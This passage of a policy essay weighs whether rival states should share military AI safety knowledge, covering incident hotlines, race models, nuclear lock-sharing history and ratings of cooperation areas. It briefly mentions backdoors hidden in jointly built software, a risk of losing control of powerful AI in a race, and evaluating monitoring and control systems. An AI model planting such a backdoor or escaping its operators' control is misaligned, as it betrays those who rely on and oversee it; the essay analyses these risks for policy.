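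The proceedings give companies a much larger role than the American-Chinese plan does. Most developers of foundation models are private, so the participants thought either laboratories or governments could carry out the measures. A laboratory could warn a foreign counterpart within minutes, before a ministry had heard of the problem. But a company cannot speak for an army, and a foreign government might suspect that the company's own government had written the warning.

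The proceedings also distinguish accidents, in which an AI system malfunctions, from cases in which leaders or operators make a crisis worse by using AI inappropriately. This distinction would be useful on a reporting form. In the case of the Chinese ship, the chatbot gave a wrong answer and people passed it on without enough checking, so correcting the software would have fixed only the first problem.

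### A false report can cover an attack

A state could order an attack and then use the channel to call it a malfunction. This excuse works best when the rival already believes that the boats often misfire, as the earlier probability calculation showed. The channel might make the lie more effective by delivering it quickly, privately and in an official format.

Supporters of a channel can answer that a state could tell the same lie without one, for example at a press conference. A channel lets the two sides agree beforehand on what a state must do when it reports a malfunction. They might require the owner to withdraw all boats of the same type, preserve their logs and explain the fault within a month. Withdrawal would interrupt some of an honest navy's patrols, but it would also stop a navy that had fired deliberately from using those boats to attack again. The rival can check from outside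 whether the boats have returned to port.

These conditions work better for a single shot than for a large attack, because a state that can destroy its targets within an hour loses little by withdrawing its boats afterwards. The rival should treat a notice as a reason to delay retaliation while keeping its defences up. It should give the notice less weight when the damage is greater or the supposed accident is unusually convenient for the owner.

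### The rival may not answer

China has broken off military contacts when relations were bad, which is when a warning is most likely to matter. The maritime safety meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which cites the South China Morning Post. A government that suspends meetings to show displeasure might also suspend a hotline.

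The comparison is not exact, because ignoring an incident notice could lead to war over an accident, a greater danger than losing a discussion by cancelling a meeting. The US-Soviet hotline remained in use in 1973, when the two countries were backing opposite sides in a war. Triolo also thinks that an incident channel could remain useful in tense periods, depending on how well it protects sensitive information. Still, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific waited a long time to speak to Chinese counterparts without success, so it would be rash to assume that Beijing will always answer.

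A warning can be useful even if the other side refuses to reply. If the duty officer in Beijing reads that an American boat fired by mistake and is withdrawing, Chinese leaders can take this into account. The two sides could agree to keep receiving notices even when they suspend all other talks, and to exchange a test message every day. If a test message did not arrive, they would learn that the line was down before they needed it, and the sender could try an embassy or a third country instead.

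## How shared safety knowledge could make a rival stronger

Suppose two navies routinely warn each other about misfires, and one then shows the other how it finds the faults that cause them. The other navy's patrol boats will cause fewer accidents in peacetime. They will probably also fight better, because engineers who learn why a boat mistakes a fishing rod for a rifle also learn how to make it recognise a rifle. This overlap is hard to avoid because militaries test weapons largely to make sure they will work in battle. Governments therefore have to decide whether a reliable enemy weapon is more dangerous than an accident-prone one, a question CNAS left to them.

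### What the sharing state stands to lose

Sharing safety knowledge can make a rival's weapons more effective. If 70 of its 100 boats normally complete their missions and better testing raises that to 90, the rival gains as much as it would by building about 29 more boats of the old kind. In civilian research, too, work on safety can also improve capability. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind that people prefer. This method makes models both safer and more capable. Such an advance may help every country equally, or it may help a rival catch up, which is a greater concern for a state that believes it is ahead.

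A state that shares safety knowledge can also expose its own weak points. A navy can hardly explain how it found a fault without revealing that its boats once had it, and some may still have it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could hide a backdoor, a secret means of access, in jointly built software. In a simulator for testing patrol boats, a backdoor might let the partner read or falsify the results.

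The third risk is that the rival may use its systems more boldly. A government that distrusts its autonomous boats will keep them near its own coast. Once its engineers can show that the boats seldom misfire, it may send them to a disputed reef. CNAS expects that AI could change how much risk leaders accept, because they think that fewer of their own people are in danger or that the machines are more precise. Leaders may also trust the boats too much. The tests might cover fishing boats in calm water, while the reef has ferries, storms and foreign warships.

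### A break-even point

A government can write the choice as an inequality. It should share if

(*r*₀ − *r*₁) × *H* > *w* × *L*,

where *r*₀ is the yearly risk of a serious accident without sharing, *r*₁ the risk with sharing, *H* the harm that such an accident would do to the sharing state, *w* the yearly risk of war with the rival, and *L* the extra loss in that war because the rival is better armed. *H* and *L* can be in any unit, as long as it is the same one.

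Suppose that sharing cuts the yearly accident risk from 2% to 1%, that an accident does 100 units of harm, and that a better-armed rival would inflict 50 extra units in a war. These numbers are invented. Sharing then prevents an average of 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit of harm a year and adds an average of 50 × *w*, where *w* is the yearly risk of war. It reduces total expected harm only if *w* is below 2%. Two officials who agree on all the other numbers can therefore disagree about sharing if one puts the risk of war at 1% a year and the other at 3%.

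The calculation leaves out several things, some of which favour sharing. One is that accidents can cause wars. Suppose that one accident in ten leads to a war, and that the sharing state loses 1,000 units in a war even without the rival's improvements. Preventing one accident a century then also prevents one war every thousand years, which saves the state another unit a year on average. The break-even risk of war from other causes rises from 2% to 3.9%.

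The rival may also learn the same things without help. If there is a 50% chance that it would soon have discovered all of them anyway, both sides of the inequality halve, so the break-even point stays at 2% and the decision matters less. But the rival may discover some things sooner than others, especially if it is in a hurry and runs its wartime tests first. If it would have made half of the wartime improvement by itself and none of the peacetime improvement, *L* falls to 25 and the break-even point rises to 4%.

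The rival may also share its own methods in return. Suppose these cut the risk of a serious accident with the first navy's boats from 2% to 1.5%. At 100 units per accident, the two fleets' safety gains now add up to 1.5 units a year, and the break-even point is 3%. If the first navy's boats also fight better as a result, *L* shrinks as well, because the two fleets' gains in battle partly cancel out.

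Other corrections weaken the case for sharing. If exposing its own weak points would add 50 units to the navy's losses in a war, the break-even point falls to 1%. It also falls to 1% if the rival trusts its boats more and sends them out 50% more often, because the accident risk then drops only to 1.5%. If the rival doubles its patrols, the accident risk doesn't drop at all, so the sharing state strengthens its rival and gains nothing.

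Bolder use could also make war more likely. A war against the better-armed rival would cause a loss of 1,050 units, so raising the yearly risk of war by just 0.1 percentage points would add an expected loss of 1.05 units a year, slightly more than the loss from accidents that sharing prevents in the basic example. If sharing instead improved relations enough to lower the risk of war by 0.1 points, its benefit would roughly double. Nobody can measure a change that small, so governments may have to base their decision on a guess about how sharing affects the risk of war.

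Finally, a state cannot take back knowledge it has shared. If the yearly risk of war is 1% for the first five years and 5% for the next five, the average over ten years is 3%, and sharing is a mistake even though it benefits the state in the first year. The later risk matters less for knowledge that goes out of date quickly, such as a method for testing one generation of software.

### When racers know how close they are

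The inequality treats most of the rival's choices as fixed. In race models, each side instead chooses how careful to be based on what it expects the other to do. Some of these models include what happens when competitors learn how capable the others are. A navy partly reveals its own capability when it publishes test results.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The model works as follows:

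- Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
- If the winner chose safety level *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
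- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose competitor succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between them. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *e* is 1, µ is 2, and two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, which both teams know. The weaker team could score 1.2 by abandoning all precautions. To be sure of staying ahead, the stronger team can keep a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the weaker team's capability were 0.4, the stronger team could take every precaution and still win with a score of 0.5.

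If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger one cannot tell these two situations apart, so it chooses a safety level of 0.75 in both. If the teams don't even know their own capabilities, a small cut in safety improves their chances too little to justify the danger, and with these numbers both choose complete safety. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster.

| What the teams know | Capabilities 1.5 and 1.2 | Capabilities 1.5 and 0.4 | Average over all pairs |
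|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 0% | 42% |

Knowing each other's capabilities makes a lopsided race safer but a close one much more dangerous, and with these numbers the teams are worse off on average. If *e* and µ are both 0.5, however, that knowledge lowers the average risk from 78%, when each team knows only its own capability, to 67%, when the teams know both.

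In this model the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Their racers are two states developing a dangerous military technology. If one state's score is higher by *d*, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.3, a state wins 57% of the time if *m* is 1 and 86% of the time if *m* is 6. When *m* is low, cutting corners gains a state little, so even close rivals stay fairly careful. The main effect of openness is then that a state which learns it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up. In their main simulation, where enmity is high, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous above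 that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without proving they had them, and the United States, believing it was far behind, built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. But the example only partly supports the model, because the United States kept building even with accurate information and had built more than 1,000 by 1965.

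An experiment with human players also casts some doubt on the idea that a state will relax once it knows it is behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a game that lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Players took more risks when they fell behind. Players in a short game may enjoy a gamble that a defence ministry would refuse, but the result is a reason not to assume that a weaker rival will accept being behind.

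A newer model supports openness more strongly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that can change their speed at any moment, whereas each side in the two models above makes one permanent decision about safety. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the companies risk a shared disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of it. Each can hold back on the understanding that the other will too, and resume racing if the other breaks away. Openness makes this restraint easier to sustain, because if new capabilities stay hidden for some time, a company that breaks away can build a bigger lead before the other responds, which makes breaking away more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

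The models therefore disagree partly because they differ on whether rivals can respond to what they learn. Two navies that publish test results every year and can adjust their plans each time are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's companies, while two governments making a single rushed decision before a war are closer to Armstrong and colleagues' teams.

### How safety gains turn into speed

Those models concern knowledge of how capable a rival is. Knowledge of how to make a system safer raises a different problem, because the recipient can choose how to use it. Suppose a navy needs a year to run 1,000 trials of a new boat, which can support a claim that its misfire rate is below about 1 in 330. A rival then gives it a testing method three times as fast. The navy could run 3,000 trials in the year and support a claim of less than 1 in 1,000, or it could stop at 1,000 trials and send the boat to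 sea eight months early, no safer than before.

The same choice arises inside the software. Suppose a recognition program misses 1 hostile vehicle in 10 and wrongly flags 1 harmless vehicle in 1,000. Better engineering might let an army either cut false alarms to 1 in 10,000 without missing more hostile vehicles, or keep the same false alarm rate and miss only 1 hostile vehicle in 100. A foreign state that helped with the engineering would hope for fewer false alarms, but a general preparing for war might prefer fewer misses.

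When an activity becomes safer, people take more risk, which economists call risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* applies this to a race. If a safety breakthrough reaches every competitor, each can build a system as powerful as before with less risk, or a more powerful one with the same risk as before. Competition pushes them towards the more powerful one, so the breakthrough may make nobody safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they understand it. In this model, total risk can even rise, because making the riskiest version safer can tempt states to use it instead of a milder one.

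Modeling Cooperation considers such a rise highly unlikely in practice because it depends on restrictive assumptions. In most activities, such as driving with a seat belt, people offset only part of the safety gain by taking more risks. In the model, if a competitor already pushes its systems as hard as it can, any safety improvement lowers the risk, because the competitor has no more performance to gain. A careful competitor can use the improvement to push its systems harder. This has the surprising implication that a navy that already sends untested boats everywhere is a better recipient of safety knowledge than one that keeps its boats in port out of caution. However, the reckless navy would still have to bother to use the knowledge, and its boats would also become more dangerous in a war.

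Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that the kind of safety gain matters too. In their model, faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, because companies can advance faster without getting ahead of that research. But reducing the risk of disaster when companies are a given distance ahead of safety research makes racing more attractive. Knowledge that helps both sides understand new systems sooner should therefore do more to encourage restraint than knowledge that makes it less dangerous to use systems nobody understands.

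### Military AI has no single finishing line

These models only partly suit military AI, because most assume a prize so large that coming second is a grave loss. A navy whose rival fields a better patrol boat can field its own months later, so neither gains a lasting advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting over a new fighter jet or tank, because the loser ends up only slightly worse off. In their terms, enmity is low for such weapons even if the governments detest each other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, finds that scholars tend not to regard AI competition as a whole as an arms race, because AI has so many uses, but agree that it could include an arms race in military applications.

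The models fit better where leaders believe, rightly or wrongly, that one advance would be decisive, such as software that could find all of a rival's missile submarines, or an AI system far more capable than people. Officials might then take enormous risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control of their own AI rather than fall behind.

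In the basic models, only the winner's precautions matter. But when both navies put patrol boats to sea, either navy's boats can cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues also study a version of their model in which the loser's precautions count, and find it more dangerous. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, so it takes fewer. For example, if neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both states' precautions count equally, each takes only 55% of the precautions it would take if only the winner's mattered, provided it would not have taken the maximum in that case. Safety knowledge that makes precautions less burdensome could help correct this, although a state might still use it to go faster.

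The models also usually include only a few competitors, while dozens of states are buying military AI. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually increase the danger, and UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a similar result from a newer model of competition between companies. A state that shares information with one rival should expect others to learn it eventually, including some it would not have chosen to help.

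Last, in these models a disaster harms everyone equally. That is roughly true of a nuclear war started by a false alarm. But if a drone crashes on its own runway, its owner bears nearly all of the loss, and a rival may welcome the crash.

### Is a reliable enemy better than an erratic one?

Those who want a rival's weapons to be reliable argue that an erratic one could kill their own sailors and start a war that neither government wanted. In the 2021 CNAS panel discussion *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*, Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out that the United States had given the Soviet Union technology for securing nuclear weapons because both sides gained if no rogue officer could use one. Toner thought that some ways of making AI more robust and reliable might also be worth offering to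 adversaries, depending on the specifics. Scharre said on the same panel that the Chinese military experts he had met were deeply concerned about keeping human control of the technology. If their concern is typical, a Chinese navy might well use better safety methods to keep its boats under control.

The case for sharing safety knowledge with a rival is strongest in peacetime and between states that seldom fight. It also depends on the rival's leaders choosing caution when they are able to. If they have avoided a confrontation only because they don't trust their AI systems, making those systems reliable removes their reason for restraint.

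Bucknall and colleagues report that some people consider cooperation with rivals on AI an unacceptable risk to national security. This view is easiest to defend during a war. The risk of war in the basic example is then 100%, so sharing causes a loss of 50 units to prevent a loss of 1, and no army would help make its enemy's drones more reliable. Even in peacetime, a rival that doubts its weapons may hesitate to attack, which protects its neighbours.

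But the advantage from a rival's faults may be brief, because an army that discovers in the first week of a war that its drones fail in fog will work hard to fix them. The same faults are a danger throughout the years of peace before the war. Refusing to share anything also means forgoing whatever the rival would have given in return. Horowitz argued on the panel that the United States would lose nothing by speaking openly about the limits of existing tests, which helps nobody build a weapon.

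A third group says it depends on who leads. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the weaker state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully and checks that they do not divert material to weapons. When the benefit of leading is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the states is neither too wide nor too narrow. A plausible reason is that a state far behind has little to give up, while a state just behind could use the leader's help to overtake it.

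*Safety Not Guaranteed* also links the gap to how much risk the laggard takes. A capable laggard with high enmity will take great risks because it still has a chance of winning if it cuts corners, whereas one that is weak or doesn't much mind losing will not. The shared risk falls if the capable laggard catches up, so helping it could prevent a disaster. Unfortunately, this is also the rival a government would least like to strengthen, because it is hostile, able and nearly level already.

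### Early warning and strike drones

The type of system can matter more than who leads. The table applies the inequality to an early-warning system and a strike drone, using invented figures, and repeats the patrol boat for comparison.

| System | Yearly accident risk without and with sharing | Harm of an accident | Extra loss in a war | Break-even yearly risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 0.2% and 0.1% | 10,000 | 20 | 50% |
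| Patrol boat | 2% and 1% | 100 | 50 | 2% |
| Strike drone | 2% and 1% | 20 | 200 | 0.1% |

If a rival's early-warning system mistakes a flock of geese for missiles, the rival's leaders may launch a nuclear attack on the sharing state. The danger is greater because, as CNAS notes, real attacks are so rare that developers have little data to train software to recognise one. Making the system more accurate mainly denies the sharing state the chance of a surprise attack. A state that plans no such attack loses little by helping, so its break-even point is very high.

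A rival's strike drone destroys the sharing state's tanks and kills its soldiers when it works well, but often misses or hits the rival's own troops when it fails. On these figures, a government should help only if it expects war less than once in a thousand years. These figures count only harm to the sharing state, though. A drone that recognises tanks more accurately may also hit fewer schools, and a government that cared about civilian deaths wherever they happened would subtract the deaths avoided from the extra loss. That could raise the break-even point considerably, although a better drone might also fly more missions.

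Sharing safety knowledge has risks even for early-warning systems. Leaders who trust their system more may give themselves less time to check an alarm. If false alarms become half as common but leaders are twice as likely to act on one, the risk of an accidental attack stays the same. A rival may also use the knowledge in other systems, since a test of whether software can tell geese from missiles would help engineers who build air defences. The extra loss in a war could then be much more than 20 units. But if the safety gain stayed the same, the extra loss would have to exceed 1,000 units before the break-even risk of war fell below 1% a year.

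## Which safety knowledge can be passed on without giving too much away

A government that wants to make a rival's military AI safer must decide what to tell it. The United States has faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons since the early 1960s, and has helped some rivals secure their weapons but refused others. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares four of these cases and argues that much depended on how complex the technology was. American officials could share a simple device by describing it, but sharing a complex one required engineers who knew and trusted each other.

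### A lock and a sensor

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. It protects against thieves and rogue officers. If the code has four digits and a thief can try one code every five seconds, trying all 10,000 would take about 14 hours. If the code has six digits and the lock disables the weapon after five wrong guesses, the thief's chance of success is 1 in 200,000. Engineers could add the early locks to existing weapons, but they build later ones deep into the warhead so that a thief cannot bypass the lock without ruining the weapon.

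An environmental sensing device mainly protects against accidents. It keeps a weapon from arming until it senses the physical conditions of real use, such as the long acceleration of a missile launch. A warhead that falls off a lorry doesn't undergo that acceleration, so it stays unarmed.

The idea is easy to state, but the device is much harder to build. If the sensor triggers too easily, a crash might arm the warhead, and if it doesn't trigger easily enough, the warhead will fail in a war. To set it correctly, engineers have to know exactly how a particular missile flies. A foreign adviser would therefore need information that the missile's owner wants to keep secret. The adviser would also have to explain how to distinguish a real flight from an accident, which could help someone trying to fool the adviser's own devices.

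Much of the skill involved is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and can't fully write down. An experienced engineer may notice that a test result looks wrong before being able to say why. Ding argues that this is why sharing safety knowledge about complex devices takes repeated contact between engineers. The engineers also have to trust each other, because an innocent question about safety can sound like an attempt to learn how the weapon works.

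### Four cases

Between 1961 and 1963, the Kennedy administration was fitting locks to American nuclear weapons and wanted the Soviet Union to use such locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. Bucknall and colleagues, citing Ding's study, note that early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information about the weapons. Soviet engineers could already build electrical switches, so they mainly needed the idea. It is less clear how much the American description influenced the locks they later built.

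From 1994 to 2007, the United States and Russia dealt with more complex technology. An agreement they signed in December 1994 let their weapons scientists exchange technical information on warhead safety and security. Their laboratories had by then been working together for about two years, so the scientists had some experience of what they could discuss without revealing a design.

The United States withheld such technology from China between 1990 and 1999. American officials feared that explaining modern locks would also reveal information about the warheads around them. Chinese and American scientists had visited each other's laboratories, but had worked together far less than American and Russian scientists had.

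Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that extremists might steal one. They helped Pakistan train guards and buy protective equipment, but they did not share the devices that go inside a warhead. Pakistani officials were also wary, because they suspected that an American device might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable the weapon.

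This fear of hidden access makes complex technology even harder to share. A state can avoid the danger by building its own device from another country's explanation, but that takes much more know-how than installing a finished one. An engineer who has worked with the foreign team for years may be willing to vouch for a component, but Pakistan had hardly any such engineers.

### Other explanations

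Ding also considers two other explanations. One is the risk of proliferation, since help with safety might teach a state how to build better weapons or make it more willing to deploy them. This explanation fits the Pakistani case well, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the states it recognises as nuclear powers from helping any other state make nuclear weapons, and Pakistan is not one of them. It fits the Chinese case less well because the treaty does recognise China, although American officials also worried about what China might pass on to others.

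The other explanation is that a president who helps a rival's nuclear programme will face criticism at home. This was especially true of helping China after its government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. But the Kennedy administration publicly described its locks only two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when helping the Soviet Union was unpopular.

Ding's explanation accounts for the Soviet case better than either of these. It may also overlap with an explanation based on political risk, because a speech needs no budget, visas or visits to secret sites, and so gives critics less to attack. There are only four cases, and the technology, the law and the politics often changed together, so nobody can separate the causes with much confidence.

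### What Hecker saw in China

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is a first-hand account of the Chinese case. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, from 1986 to 1997 and championed its cooperation with China, so he is not neutral.

He traces China's interest in locks to the early 1980s. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen and brought home a request for help with permissive action links. US Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. The idea of a coded lock had been public for about 20 years, so the Chinese scientists presumably wanted more than a description, as Ding's argument would suggest.

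Hecker visited China in March 1994 and again in October. In a paper for the Energy Department that May, he and his colleagues concluded from their contacts up to then that Chinese engineers had designed their weapons mainly for reliability and depended on careful handling for safety. For example, the weapons apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design property that prevents an accidental explosion at any one point of the conventional charge from setting off a significant nuclear explosion. The Americans also suspected that Russia might already have helped China with locks. If so, the American refusal had kept little from China and left Russia to supply the help.

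In October his Chinese hosts proposed a long list of subjects for cooperation. It included the protection of nuclear materials, but also shock-wave physics and computational physics, which are useful for designing warheads. They told Hecker that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer, and they conducted one during the week of his visit without his knowledge. According to later research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, that test demonstrated principles for a more advanced warhead. The interest in safety was also real, as another test, in July 1996, involved an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident.

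The US State Department confined the programme to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials, and officials from several agencies supervised it. Hecker complains that the American laboratories lost their close ties with Chinese weapons scientists as a result. Even with these restrictions, the two sides demonstrated a complete system for protecting nuclear materials at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998.

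It ended the following year, after a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage, but thought Chinese scientists had probably used it to inform their own designs rather than to copy American ones. The panel also pointed out that scientific contacts could be valuable for safety. Hecker writes that nobody has ever proved the allegations of spying at Los Alamos.

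China's weapons laboratory later wanted to resume work, but a Chinese general insisted on a letter stating that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Officials in the George W. Bush administration could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial", and the laboratories never restored the programme.

This history supports Ding's view that sharing complex knowledge requires close contact, but it also shows how much engineers' chances to build trust depend on politics. The scientists got on well from the start, but their governments first limited what they could discuss and then stopped them from meeting.

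### The "how" and the "what"

Hecker thinks China cared less about the details of particular weapons (the "what") than about how American laboratories trained people, ran experiments and checked their computer models against the results (the "how"). He thinks Americans have misunderstood this. Good working methods can serve an institution for decades, long after a stolen design has gone out of date. Chinese scientists who returned from the United States brought back knowledge of these methods, and Hecker describes China's weapons laboratory today as a modern, science-driven institution modelled partly on the American ones.

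Ding's lesson is therefore less comfortable for a government worried about leaks, because the long contact that allows engineers to share a complex safety device also gives them time to learn how the other side works. If a navy shared safety knowledge about its autonomous boats this way, a rival could learn the habits of a good test team, such as how it chooses difficult trials or decides that a simulator is no longer realistic enough. These habits make boats both safer and more effective, and the rival would still have them after the current boats are scrapped.

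Hecker would reply that refusing contact did not stop China from learning. China built most of the new institutions after 1999, when cooperation between the American and Chinese weapons laboratories had ended. It also worked closely with Russian laboratories, and the public record of that work has a great deal about weapons science but little about safety. The United States lost one of its few ways to learn about the Chinese programme.

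American experts continued to work with Chinese civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. Hecker believes that such work eventually improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, including military ones, but he does not know how much the military sites adopted because the Americans had lost direct contact. Civilian cooperation may therefore be a safer way to spread good practice, but the state that offers it may never find out whether military sites adopted what it shared.

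Hecker, by then at Stanford University, also found a way to work with Chinese weapons experts again while giving away less. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a series of workshops from 2014 to 2020. The organisers largely avoided leaking technology by having participants analyse threats, such as a terrorist attack with radioactive material, and work out what a defence would have to do. Neither side had to show the other how to build its equipment. The organisers reasoned that China could by then build whatever it considered essential. The approach would do little for a partner that understood the threat but lacked the skill to respond.

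The pandemic halted the workshops in 2020. Official cooperation on nuclear security has since broken down as well, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington. Experts still meet unofficially, and held a dialogue near Beijing in July 2026.

### A permissive action link for AI

Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' advanced research arm, has called for a "permissive action link for AI". So has the National Security Commission on AI (2021), an advisory body that Congress created and on which he served. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also draws on the nuclear example, arguing that the United States may again find that making its competitors safer serves its own interests, and that a record of contact between experts matters.

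The comparison works best for an actual lock. Suppose the gun on a patrol boat cannot fire until an officer sends it a code. Engineers can place the lock between the software and the gun, so it works the same way however the software recognises targets. A navy could describe this arrangement to a rival in a paragraph. The description would not help the rival's boats find targets, and nobody could use it to unlock the navy's guns without the secret code. However, it would confirm that jamming the radio keeps the gun from firing.

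Anyone who hears a description of a failure can use it to make the boat fail, without needing any other secret. A government therefore needs more than Ding's distinction between simple and complex technology. The distinction shows how easily knowledge can be passed on, but a weakness can be as easy to describe as a lock, so it doesn't show whether sharing the knowledge would help an adversary.

AI engineers could also build something like an environmental sensing device, which would keep the gun locked unless the boat was in conditions like those in which the navy had tested it. In unusually thick fog, or among more ferries than the tests had included, the boat would have to signal for help. This device, too, would be harder to build than to describe. A check that is too lax would let the boat fire in untested conditions, and one that is too strict would disable the boat when it is needed.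 An adviser would have to study the boat's sensors and test data to get the setting right.

Much of what makes recognition software safer is part of the program itself. Better training pictures, for example, change how the program behaves in war as well as in peace. A lock on a bomb is a separate device, so an American officer could tell a Soviet one how to lock a bomb without making the bomb more powerful.

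Software is also easier to copy than a mechanical device. A good simulator contains some of its makers' know-how, and another navy can run it without meeting them. AI coding tools may also make it easier to build a working version of a method from a written description. Complex safety knowledge should therefore be easier to share than it was in the 1990s, but also harder to keep within one country.

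The recipient's fear of hidden access also depends on the type of software. Foreign engineers can read an ordinary program's source code and build it themselves, which is a better safeguard than Pakistan could have had with a sealed component. They cannot read a large neural network in the same way, so a navy that would accept a rival's testing program might still refuse a neural network that monitors its boats for errors.

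### Sorting AI safety research by risk

Bucknall and colleagues offer a more systematic way to compare types of knowledge. They consider AI safety research in general, not research on weapons, and ask four questions about any area in which rivals might cooperate. Would cooperation push forward the most advanced AI, including dangerous abilities? Would it help the rival more than the state sharing the knowledge? Would it expose other sensitive information? And would it give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by tampering with a shared system?

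They apply these questions to four areas. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developers used. Protocols are written procedures and good practice. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software tools. Evaluations are methods for testing what a system can do and how safe it is. The table summarizes their ratings.

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
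|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They conclude that verification and protocols are the more suitable areas, though they do not advise rivals to avoid the other two.

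Protocols get the lowest risk ratings because they mostly put existing knowledge into an agreed form. The ratings hold only if rivals keep to what both already know, which also limits the benefit. If two rival navies both know that a software update calls for new trials, a protocol that states this teaches neither of them anything, though each can then hold the other to it. If only one navy knows how to choose the trials, a protocol that includes the method would do more for safety but would no longer deserve the lowest rating.

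Verification methods can expose secrets when inspectors see more than they need to. An inspector who visits a data centre to count its chips may also notice how its owner protects it. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, which limited what each could see. For AI, they suggest that rivals develop verification tools openly and pay outsiders who find flaws, so that neither can easily hide a way to cheat. If such tools worked, they would help address the lack of any measurement of AI that experts on both sides would accept, a problem that Fujimoto and Benz identified.

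Evaluations are riskier to share because a method for finding out what a system can do may also improve it. For example, researchers found that language models performed much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step". A good tester needs to know such techniques, but they also help anyone who wants a more capable model. Sharing a difficult set of test pictures for a patrol boat's software would carry the same risk, because the rival could train its own software on them.

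Rivals can reduce this risk by testing the safeguards around a system instead of the system itself. Bucknall and colleagues think that work on evaluating monitoring and control systems avoids some of the dangers of evaluating models directly. Two navies could compare ways of checking that a stop command reaches a boat without discussing how the boat recognises a target.

The ratings are reasoned judgments, not measurements, and the study deliberately excludes the specific benefits of cooperation. The ratings also do not apply directly to weapons. A small improvement in a general testing tool may have little effect on the balance between two countries' AI industries, but an equally small improvement in a missile's guidance could decide a battle.

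Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish collaboration, in which rivals work together, from coordination, in which they pursue shared goals separately. Coordination gives engineers fewer chances to learn each other's secrets, but also fewer to build trust. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic but vital. In Ding's terms, parallel work should be enough to spread a simple idea but not the know-how for a complex device.

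### Seven kinds of military knowledge

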